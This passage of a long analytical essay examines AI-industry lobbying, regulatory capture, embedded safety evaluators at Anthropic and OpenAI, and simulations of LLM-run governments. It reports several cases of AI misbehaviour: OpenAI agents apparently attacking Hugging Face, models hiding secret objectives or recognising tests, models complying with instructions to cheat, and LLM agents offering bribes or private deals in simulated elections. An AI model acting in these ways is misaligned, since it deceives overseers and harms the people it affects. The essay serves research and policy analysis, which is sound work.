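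The summary of the final law no longer includes this presumption. According to the summary, the law requires a state agency to choose the verification organisations by 2028 and set up working groups on standards. The summary mentions no duty for developers to use these organisations. The law therefore adds little to rivals' costs, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave up little by supporting it. Their support is weak evidence of either public spirit or a plan to exclude competitors.

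The largest developers could still gain influence through the working groups, since they have the most technical staff to send. American courts often treat compliance with an industry standard as some evidence of care, so a weak standard could restore part of the protection the legislature removed.

Even a well-meaning verifier may depend on the company it investigates. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, but a verifier that can't afford that much computing can do a similar investigation only if the developer agrees to help.

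### Why leaders resist rules that should help them

SB 1047 covered only very expensive models, yet large parts of the technology industry fought it, as the AI Now Institute stresses. If strict safety rules mainly helped the leading companies, those companies should have supported the bill. They may have opposed it for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits, so their opposition doesn't prove that they would have gained nothing from it. But a law that applies only to the largest companies can hardly burden their small competitors.

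Safety regulation can help one leading AI company compete against another. SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have been easier to meet for a company that keeps its models on its own servers than for one that lets people download them. A developer that already pays for extensive safety testing also gains if the law makes its rivals do the same. When one large company supports a rule and another opposes it, both may be following their commercial interests.

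The market would be hard to enter even without safety rules. Training a frontier model can cost more than $100 million, which keeps out far more competitors than a yearly audit does. Buyers who can't judge a model's safety may also stick to well-known companies. A trusted certificate could help an unknown company show that its model is just as safe, if certification is affordable.

Safety rules can also apply to the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for use in hospitals. Weak safety standards that apply only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no regulation would, possibly because the developer does less safety work, knowing the specialist must make up the difference. Suitable standards for both companies can improve both safety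 and performance. The result is only theoretical, but it is a reason to be wary when large developers ask lawmakers to regulate the businesses that use their models rather than the developers themselves, as they did in Europe.

### Telling protection from protectionism

To judge whether a rule protects the public, it is more useful to ask whether a newcomer could comply by making a safe product than to examine the motives of the rule's supporters, because sincere campaigners and self-interested companies can support the same text. For example, any developer can in principle pass a test of whether its model helps people build biological weapons. But a rule that requires approval from a committee of existing developers, or a compliance department that only the largest companies can afford, would keep out a newcomer whose model is just as safe.

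A rule may also entrench leading companies if it gives them benefits that its safety purpose does not require. The Illinois Act spares small firms through a revenue threshold and gives large ones no legal shield, so it looks much more like public protection than a barrier to entry. Its weakness is that large developers may face lenient auditors. The early version of SB 813 gave more reason for suspicion because it offered protection from lawsuits before anyone knew how strict the certifiers would be.

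A safety law can both protect the public and strengthen the leading companies. Suppose a law removes a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, which makes it worth $1 billion a year on average. If the law also reduces competition and lets the leading companies charge their customers an extra $300 million a year, the public is still $700 million a year better off. Repealing the law would be a mistake, even though the law leaves the companies with more money to spend on influence.

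## What can keep influence from concentrating?

A government can keep a useful safety law and weaken the loop at another link. The strengths of the links multiply to give the loop's gain, so several modest reforms may be enough. If an actor's loop gain is 1.2, its advantage keeps growing. Two reforms that each weaken one link by a quarter would cut the gain to about 0.68 (1.2 × 0.75 × 0.75), and the advantage would level off. But companies and rulers can capture these reforms, as they can any other rule.

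### Less to spend

Competition policy works on the first link. A firm with strong rivals has less profit to spend on politics, and blocking a merger may also prevent the rise in lobbying that Cowgill and colleagues found after mergers. The main difficulty is that cases take years. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge ruled against the company in August 2024. A year later, he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some search data with competitors. By then, as he acknowledged, chatbots had changed the market. Firms and politicians can also misuse competition agencies. Firms complain about rivals to slow them down, and a president who influences merger decisions can ask for favours in return.

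Public computing centres would let universities and small companies work on AI without renting everything from the largest firms. The American pilot, which began in January 2024, relied partly on gifts from those firms, including $30 million in support from Nvidia and $20 million in credits from Microsoft. A government that bought its own chips would still pay the leading suppliers, but it could decide who used the chips. There is little evidence yet on whether such centres make the industry more competitive.

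Governments could also spread the returns from AI through a public fund. Alaska has saved part of its oil income since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor, facing a large deficit, cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut because the constitution protects the fund's principal but not the payments. A fund that held shares in AI companies could have the same weakness. It would also give every resident a small reason to oppose rules that reduce AI profits.

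### Influence that is harder to buy

Disclosure laws help opponents and journalists find out who is paying for a campaign, but donors can hide behind new companies, as Leading the Future's critics say it did. Spending limits act more directly. In 2016 Brazil capped spending in mayoral elections, with a formula that set much tighter caps in some towns than in otherwise similar ones. Eric Avis and colleagues found that tighter caps attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made incumbents less likely to win again. But politicians write these limits, and could set them too low for unknown challengers to introduce themselves to voters. In the United States, *Citizens United* rules out limits on independent spending.

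Cooling-off periods stop officials from lobbying their old agencies for a year or more after they leave. In the US government, some of these restrictions apply only above a certain salary, so officials can avoid them by accepting less pay. In *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022), Joseph Kalmenovitz and colleagues found an unusual number of salaries just below that level. They estimated that in agencies with broad powers and close contact with well-paying industries, about a third of regulators gave up some pay to avoid the restrictions. These regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules.

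Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more ambitious remedy in *Tripartism* (1991). They thought regulation works best when agencies and firms cooperate, with the agency ready to punish a firm that cheats. But cooperation requires giving the agency discretion, which can also let firms capture it. They would keep the discretion and add a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and be able to sue or prosecute under the same law.

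Suppose lenient treatment is worth $10 million to a factory, and winning over the inspector costs $4 million in favours. If there is also a watchdog, and winning it over costs another $4 million, the factory still comes out $2 million ahead. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted other groups to be able to compete for the watchdog's place. If a replacement would expose the deal unless it was also paid $4 million, the total cost would rise to $12 million, more than the lenient treatment is worth.

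Unions play a similar role in workplace safety. David Weil (1991) found that unionised American workplaces received more safety inspections and paid higher penalties than others, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. An overly aggressive watchdog can prosecute firms that are cooperating, which gives them less reason to cooperate. Somebody must also decide which group gets the seat, which gives industry a reason to set up a friendly one.

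### Rules that expire and agencies that don't bend

Expiry dates make political favours easier to end. Repealing a permanent favour requires the agreement of every person or body with a veto, but any one of them can end an expiring favour by refusing to renew it. If each renewal has a 70% chance, a favour has about a 34% chance of surviving three. But renewals also give lobbyists regular work and legislators regular opportunities to raise money. The American tax credit for research began as a temporary measure in 1981, and Congress kept extending it until making it permanent in 2015. Expiry dates also weaken protections, since an industry could end a safety law by blocking its renewal, so they suit licences, exemptions and subsidies better than limits on dangerous conduct.

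The source of an agency's money can matter as much as its legal powers. The US Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the savings banks it supervised, which could switch to another regulator. One of them, Washington Mutual, supplied up to 15% of the agency's revenue. Senate investigators later found that examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008, but the agency had not forced the bank to correct them before it failed. An industry-wide levy that firms can't escape by changing regulators would be safer. Funding from outside the annual budget also protects an agency from legislators, but only while they allow it. In 2025, Congress nearly halved the maximum that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve.

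Regulators with their own technical staff depend less on what companies tell them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and rates the US Food and Drug Administration strong on accountability. The agency has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, most of them narrow enough for its reviewers to assess, and it can order changes or withdraw its approval. The rating is one researcher's judgement, and the agency had not yet authorised a device based on generative AI. Companies can weaken a technical agency by hiring its best people.

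Several overlapping regulators are harder to capture than one. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, which lets researchers compare how they judge the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. A second regulator can therefore catch what a lenient one misses, as long as the firm can't choose between them. AI companies in the United States still answer to more than one government. The White House settled for a voluntary accord, but California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Overlapping regulation costs more, though, and companies can fairly complain when regulators give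 them conflicting orders.

### Protecting rulers or protecting institutions

These remedies depend on officials and courts still following the law. Protecting a state from people who try to seize it is a different problem, and much of the research on it concerns dictators. James Quinlivan described their methods in *Coup-Proofing* (1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Rulers there gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted communities, built a second army to balance the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another.

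Erica De Bruin studied data on 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 and found that coups were more likely to fail where a ruler had armed forces outside the military's command. But these forces did not deter officers from attempting coups, and creating a new one raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, probably because officers saw the new force as a threat.

The same methods can make a bad government harder to remove. A president could use a loyal AI-controlled guard to stop a coup, and then to stay in office after losing an election. Protecting an institution means dividing control so that no one, including the head of government, can use force unlawfully. American missile crews, for instance, need two officers to launch a weapon, which guards against a rogue officer, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's approval.

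A government could require several independent people to approve a dangerous use of AI, such as changing the instructions of a military system. Suppose three officials each have a 10% chance of approving an unlawful order and a 5% chance of refusing a lawful one. If they decide independently and all three must approve, an unlawful order has a 0.1% chance of being approved, and a lawful one has about a 14% chance of being blocked.

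| Approvals needed | Unlawful orders that go ahead | Lawful orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 10% | 5% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 14.3% |

Requiring two out of three officials to agree does better than relying on a single official on both counts. These figures assume that the officials decide independently, and a president who appointed all three could make the rule worthless. Having different branches of government choose them would be safer.

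### AI systems that refuse

Another way to restore the old dependence on willing soldiers and officials is to build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose AI agents that obey a broad set of laws even when the person in charge instructs them otherwise, and they warn about "AI henchmen" that would be loyal but lawless. Their proposal works best for clear crimes, such as shooting peaceful protesters. It gives less protection when the law is unclear, or when a ruler with a compliant legislature changes the law first.

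Anthropic uses a wider standard in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution bans the models outright from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. For less extreme cases, it asks them to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts and elections can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have always needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks.

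This would catch a ruler who had legalised his own takeover, but it leaves a model to judge what is legitimate. A plotter could also divide the work into tasks that each look harmless. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models but not all of its specialised ones, so it may not cover models built for governments, which may be the ones that matter most. Unlike soldiers, who may each decide differently, copies of one model share the same training, so they will tend to all refuse or all comply.

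Few public tests check whether models follow this rule, and results from related tests are mixed. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) gave people and language models instructions to cheat for money in small tasks. Most of the people refused to cheat fully, but the models usually complied. An explicit ban on that kind of cheating worked better than a general appeal to ethics, which gives some support for specific rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (Jifan Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve leading models on a large set of requests in which two values conflicted, and the models differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases. The paper traced many of these differences to gaps and contradictions in the companies' written rules, and a word like "legitimate" can leave such a gap.

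A model with a secret loyalty could pass ordinary tests, so someone has to look for the loyalty itself. In 2025 Anthropic tested automated auditors on a hidden-objective exercise it had earlier given to four human teams. A single AI auditor found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining many auditors' findings raised this to 42%. Audits with that success rate might deter a careful plotter but wouldn't be reliable enough to clear a model for military use. The audit would also need to cover the training data, and someone would have to confirm that the deployed system is the one that was audited. Even a perfect method would give little protection if the auditors worked for the company whose head might plant the loyalty.

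### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access" too. Embedded evaluators have only some of the rights of the watchdog in tripartism. They see internal information and can tell the company what they think, but they can't sue, and no regulator has to act on what they find.

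The companies choose the evaluators. Anthropic's first was Faculty, a unit of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues against such commercial ties in an open letter.

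METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, is in a stronger position. It is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments. It accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it does use their models for free.

The right to publish was harder to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports.

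Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access, with only METR at the highest. OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four evaluators and separate terms for each.

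| Evaluator | Work | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company computers and office space; no access to customer data, legal advice or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks | Limited access; needs approval to publish |
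| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months; two public reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Access limited to what the two sides agree for that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
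| Goodfire at OpenAI | How models work internally during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI's terms let evaluators see much less than an employee can. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to its staff. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. To publish something an employee tells them, they must confirm it independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to give one, they may say so.

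In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi, a blogger who follows the industry closely, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but objects that none of them will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. In reply to such criticism, OpenAI said that the field has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, as CNBC reports in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, employees who aren't sure what they may say to evaluators will probably say less.

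METR has already published findings that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. On 5 November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the previous year's rate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff, but that redactions kept it from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the missing details would have shown competitors how to go faster, a reasonable worry that also serves Anthropic's interests. The project began before the September promise and was separate from it, so it is better evidence of what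 outside access can achieve than of how the new programme is working.

An evaluator can hold back without being paid or ordered to. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They told Reuters that they changed the emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments but that, apart from the redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. Evaluators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about whether developers will invite them.

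Even full access might not be enough. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Rost argues that disclosure works well when a company is merely keeping a secret, but much less well when a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Redwood researcher Alex Mallen says it is very hard to tell from a test how a model will behave elsewhere.

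Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision before the financial crisis, and he found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks they worked in. Embedded evaluators, who lack the examiners' legal powers and public salaries, could become deferential too. Moving them between companies would make them less likely to adopt one company's outlook, but it would increase the companies' fears about trade secrets. Paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them at random would probably also help, judging by the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. California's new register of AI auditors sets standards for independence,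 but the companies still choose whom to let in.

### A state strong enough to restrain them

Most of these remedies are stronger when the government can compel AI companies to cooperate, but it can also use that power against its critics or to take control of the technology. In the dispute over Anthropic's contract terms, the president could order federal agencies to drop the company's products. If the government had also had the power to license models, it could have stopped Anthropic from selling to anyone.

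Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would counter this danger by spreading power among their four kinds of actor so that each can check the others. They distinguish economic and physical power from power over knowledge, public narratives and official decisions. This distinction is useful because an actor can be weak in one kind of power and dominant in another. A regulator might have full legal authority over a company and still rely on the company to explain what its models can do. But these checks don't guarantee a balance, since the strongest actors may cooperate.

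A government's power to forbid is less dangerous than a power to command, because a court that blocks a model's release doesn't gain the use of the model, while a ministry that takes over the developer does. Anthropic's draft federal law is closer to a power to forbid. The company's head of federal affairs says it aims to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. This works like the rule that all three officials must agree, and has the same drawback, because the department, the court or the evaluator could each prevent a justified block. It would also make the evaluator a much more valuable target for capture. The draft would override some state laws too, which would remove some of the protection that comes from having several regulators. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why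 Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi considers overriding state laws unacceptable for a federal standard this weak.

Making a regulator legally independent can't fully keep influence from concentrating, because whoever wins enough power can revoke that independence. In 2013 Mexico began a reform that created a constitutionally independent telecoms regulator, partly to restrain América Móvil. In December 2024 a new governing majority amended the constitution to abolish the regulator, and the body that replaced it belongs to the executive branch.

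## What can political science and AI safety take from each other?

Political science and AI safety have each developed methods the other could use, because political scientists work mostly from historical records and AI safety researchers often study systems that nobody has built yet.

### What AI safety researchers could borrow

An AI adviser may have little influence even if officials nearly always follow its advice, because it may mostly recommend what they would have done anyway. Suppose staff at a benefits office follow an AI system's recommendation in 90% of cases. If staff who never see the recommendation make the recommended decision in 85% of cases, the system changes only about one decision in 20. If they make it in 50% of cases, the system changes about two in five. A researcher can tell these situations apart by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases. Carpenter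 and Moss's test for capture similarly requires anyone who claims that an industry changed a policy to show that the policy would have been different without the industry's influence.

Political scientists also rarely treat a state or a company as a single person with a plan. In many AI threat models, "the company" decides to seize power and then does so. But a real company has investors, managers, engineers and suppliers who want different things. For example, some OpenAI employees objected when the company's president funded a political campaign. A more useful threat model would specify who gains from each step, who could stop it and what it would take to win over those who could.

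Division does not always protect the public, though. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examines six AI systems that states use, including Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a Chinese policing system. It finds that fragmented systems can contribute to authoritarianism, and that they escape oversight because they are decentralised. The study relies on public information about secretive systems, so it may miss a lot.

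Forecasts of AI-enabled coups would be easier to judge if they started from the base rate of coups, meaning how often they have happened in the past. Suppose an established democracy falls to a coup once in 2,000 years on average (an invented figure). A given country then has a 0.5% chance of a coup within ten years. A forecaster who puts the chance at 30% because of AI is claiming that AI will multiply the yearly risk by about 70. The base rate cannot refute this claim, because no past plotter had advanced AI, but the forecaster has to explain why the increase would be so large.

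Scenarios of gradual disempowerment also need an explanation of why the people losing influence don't stop it. If AI replaces 2% of jobs a year, the people who have just lost theirs are always a small, scattered group who no longer share a workplace. By contrast, about 11,500 Hollywood screenwriters belonged to one union in 2023, and after a 148-day strike they won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. If Olson's argument is right, people should lose influence soonest in jobs like freelance translation, where few workers belong to a union. Researchers could check that prediction within a few years.

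### What political scientists could borrow

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma. Nobody can foresee a new technology's effects, but by the time there is enough data to make them clear, changing the technology is slow and expensive, and it may be too late.

AI safety researchers ask what a system would need to do to cause a particular harm, then test new models for those capabilities. A political scientist could do the same for a tax office by listing the tasks that need willing staff and measuring each year how many an AI system can do. This would show when a government could replace its staff, but not whether it will.

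AI safety researchers also predict behaviour from what training rewards, which may differ from what the designers wanted. Government agencies get feedback too. Since the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration has had deadlines for reviewing new drugs, and Congress can easily see whether it meets them, so reviewers have a reason to decide on time even when they still have doubts. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the agency approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Agency officials disputed the data, but the study shows how to work out what incentive a target creates and then test for its effects.

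Some safeguards work only because people do the job. In 2016 Australia automated its search for welfare overpayments. Staff had been following up about 20,000 cases a year, and the new system soon sent about 20,000 letters a week. The scheme, known as Robodebt, unlawfully claimed debts from more than 400,000 people. The law still required evidence of a debt, but fewer staff were checking for it. Political scientists could identify which of an institution's safeguards would fail in the same way if software replaced the staff.

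AI developers pay people to attack their models before release, but legislators seldom test bills this way. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes LegalSim, a simulation in which AI agents look for strategies that follow legal procedure but cause harm. Such a test would have suited Mexico's *amparo*, which a company could lawfully use again and again to delay a regulator. The test could also show companies which loopholes to exploit, so legislators would need to close a loophole before disclosing it.

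### Two attempts to connect the fields

The American Political Science Association created a task force on AI in autumn 2025 (APSA, 2026). Its report, *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science* (Persily and Tucker, 2026), has twelve chapters by close to 60 scholars, on subjects including elections, public opinion, national security, jobs, public administration and how to teach political science. The opening chapter, *Introduction* (2026), notes that several other chapters discuss the unprecedented power of a few AI corporations and the lack of agreed benchmarks for evaluating AI.

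In Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* (2026), the chapter *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* contains a useful warning for anyone predicting a political backlash from lost jobs: current models differ widely on which occupations AI threatens. The chapter also discusses the technology industry's interest in regulatory capture. But the report lists neither lobbying by AI companies nor loss of control over AI systems among its main topics, so it seems to treat both as side issues.

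AI safety researchers made the other attempt in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, led from the research group EuroSafeAI. The draft treats government as a loop that processes information. Citizens send in votes, comments and complaints, institutions turn these into decisions, and citizens react to the results. This loop corrects mistakes, unlike the one through which a firm turns money into favourable rules. The draft describes seven ways AI could weaken it.

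| Threat | What could go wrong | Role of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on a few similar models, and public debate contains fewer ideas | Current methods contribute |
| Belief reinforcement | Personal assistants agree with users, who become less willing to change their minds | Current methods contribute |
| Congested bureaucracy | Automated comments and appeals exceed what staff can handle | Persists regardless |
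| Epistemic flood | Plausible content becomes much cheaper to produce than to check | Persists regardless |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reliably establish why an AI system made a decision | Better methods would help |
| Normative centralisation | A government that buys a model also gets its developer's values | Current methods contribute |
| Power concentration | Governments depend less on citizens and more on AI providers | Persists regardless |

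Congestion can cause harm without any deception. Suppose an agency has time to read 1,000 comments. If 500 people send one each, it reads them all. If everyone uses AI to send ten, the agency receives 5,000 and can read only a fifth. Someone who sends ten different comments then has an 89% chance that the agency reads at least one, compared with 20% for someone who sends one. Everyone therefore has a reason to send more, although everyone was better off when each person sent one.

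Of the seven threats, power concentration comes closest to lobbying, though none is specifically about it. The February version, *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, listed six threats and did not include power concentration. The March draft argues that AI providers may gain political influence as governments come to depend on them, but it does not examine how that influence could change rules or how the changed rules could bring in money. It also presents the link between oil revenue and weak democracy as consistent, although Haber and Menaldo found evidence against such a link.

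The draft could also use more of the comparisons that political scientists insist on. It describes how Taiwan asked 447 randomly selected citizens to propose rules against fake advertisements that impersonated public figures. Legislators passed a law, and such advertisements fell by 94% within a year. Without a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fall the law caused, or whether legislators would have passed the same law without the citizens' advice.

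### Simulated governments

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend using AI agents to simulate institutions, for example to find out how many automated comments a public consultation can receive before it stops being useful. Other researchers have already built simulated governments, mostly to see whether the agents behave corruptly.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) puts five agents in a 20-round game. Each agent receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so an agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each one it contributes. A manager can punish or reward the others, and in the version with elections, the agents vote for a manager every five rounds.

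When the manager's post had no salary, only agents based on Claude and Qwen offered private deals. When it came with a salary of five tokens a round, agents based on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did too, and only those based on GPT-4o never did. This suggests that agents bargain more for an office when it is more valuable. But every agent starts each round with the same 20 tokens, so a manager cannot save its salary to spend on the next election. The game therefore does not test whether winning office makes an agent stronger in later elections.

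Seyedin and colleagues also report that groups of agents based on the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, while mixed groups did so in 8.3% of theirs. This difference could be due to chance. If same-model groups also had an 8.3% chance of replacing the manager in each election, and the elections were independent, there would still be about a 10% chance of no replacements in all 27.

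Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, used 21 to 28 agents, each playing an institution such as a treasury or a parliament. They compared three invented systems, which they called communist, federal and socialist, and used another AI model as a judge to look for corruption in the transcripts. With GPT-5 mini, the judge found bribery, favouritism or similar abuses in 75% of communist runs, 42% of federal runs and 30% of socialist runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 10%, 60% and 0% respectively.

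They conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, unless a model is so capable that it overwhelms any structure. The results only partly support this. The socialist system did best with both models, but the other two systems swapped places from one model to the other. A small Qwen model failed in every run under every system, yet a larger Qwen model did slightly better, which does not fit the claim about capability. Each figure comes from only 8 to 12 runs, so a single run can change it by about ten percentage points.

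The measure also marks a whole run as corrupt if one passage is flagged, so systems with longer transcripts could look more corrupt. If each passage had a 1% chance of being flagged, a run with 100 passages would have a 63% chance of being marked corrupt, and one with 200 would have an 87% chance. The measure excludes regulatory capture and state capture, which Vedanta and Kumaraguru counted only in a broader measure.

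*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated 17 language-model agents governing an imaginary country through ten sessions, a budget crisis and a water shortage. An index of language about keeping power fell from 1.85 to 0.92 when the agents had a charter, and to 0.45 when they also had an AI mediator. But the charter consisted of instructions in the agents' prompts, including one to put public welfare first, so the result may mainly show that language models adopt the wording of their instructions. It may not apply to human politicians, who do not become public-spirited by reading a constitution.

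Other simulations come closer to lawmaking. In *NomicLaw* (2025), an agent earns points when others vote for a rule it proposed. In *Law in Silico* (2025), an AI legislature reviews lawsuits and changes the law if it finds a gap. A simulation of the full feedback loop would let agents use what they gain from one rule to help pass the next.

It is still uncertain whether any of these results apply to people. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review by Larooij and Törnberg, found that researchers had not yet shown that such simulations reproduce human behavior well enough to be useful to social science. According to *GPS-Bench* (2026), 15 of the 35 studies in the review judged their simulations only by whether the results looked plausible.

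The agents are also biased. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites research showing that they drift towards an "average persona", and *Digital Pantheon* (2026) cites evidence that they favour the positions of dominant parties. These are serious flaws in a study of power, where the outcome may depend on one unusually ambitious minister or one stubborn opponent. Results are better for some narrow tasks. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) describes a simulation of European Parliament votes that scored 0.793 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, but warns that such results change with the wording of the prompt.

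*GPS-Bench* offers a better check. It simulates political actors from public records and scores the simulations against what the real actors did. But a model may have memorized famous events during training, so the best test would use decisions officials made after training ended.

### A joint study of the loop

Researchers from both fields could test the feedback loop on AI rules. They would start with a complete list of bills and proposed regulations on AI from the EU, Congress and the American states between 2023 and 2027. State legislators alone introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025. The researchers would draw a random sample, including bills that died in committee, because studying only famous laws would miss favours that drew little attention and campaigns that failed. They would then divide each proposal into provisions, such as an audit duty or a maximum fine.

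For each provision, the researchers would record the date of every draft and of every company position they could find in letters, testimony, meeting registers and lobbying reports. A request could count as a cause only if the company made it before the change. A lobbyist might have asked for something legislators already planned, so they would also record who first proposed the change. People who did not know which requests came from companies would judge whether the next draft granted each request.

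The comparison group would be similar provisions that no company opposed, such as an audit duty in another state with a similar legislature. Suppose legislators weakened 40% of 200 opposed provisions and 30% of 200 unopposed ones. The gap of ten percentage points would have a margin of error of about nine points, so a much smaller study would be of little use.

Companies choose which provisions to oppose, and that could distort this comparison. If they mostly oppose provisions that legislators already doubt, they will look more influential than they are. To address this, the researchers could work out incentives in advance, as AI safety researchers often do, by estimating what each provision would cost each company and predicting which provisions the company would oppose. The most useful comparisons would be provisions that a company had good reason to oppose but no time to fight, because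 legislators added them days before a vote.

A second part of the study would test whether a favourable rule leads to more political spending. Europe's delay of its high-risk rules saved money for firms that sell software for screening job applicants, but not for firms that sell similar software the rules don't cover. Researchers could compare how the two groups' lobbying budgets changed afterwards. If firms in the first group saved an average of €1 million each and raised their lobbying spending by an average of €10,000 more than firms in the second, they reinvested 1% of the gain in lobbying, which their total lobbying budgets alone wouldn't show.

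The first group might also lobby more because its rules were still unsettled. Developers of general-purpose models would provide a partial check, since they faced new rules without a delay. A separate team should look for ways a company could influence a rule without appearing in the data, such as through a trade association.

The researchers should publish in advance which results would count against the loop. The loop would appear to be broken for these rules if legislators weakened opposed provisions no more often than similar unopposed ones, or if firms that saved money increased their political spending no more than the comparison firms did. Either conclusion would require a study large enough to detect a modest effect. If both links held but even the highest plausible loop gain was below one, the loop would exist but level off.

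### Words, time and money

Political scientists and AI safety researchers working together would first have to agree on what terms like "power" mean. Power in Turner and colleagues' theorem is much broader than political power. A company that invents a cheaper chip immediately has more power in the theorem's sense, but it gains political power only if it can use the money it makes to change what others do.

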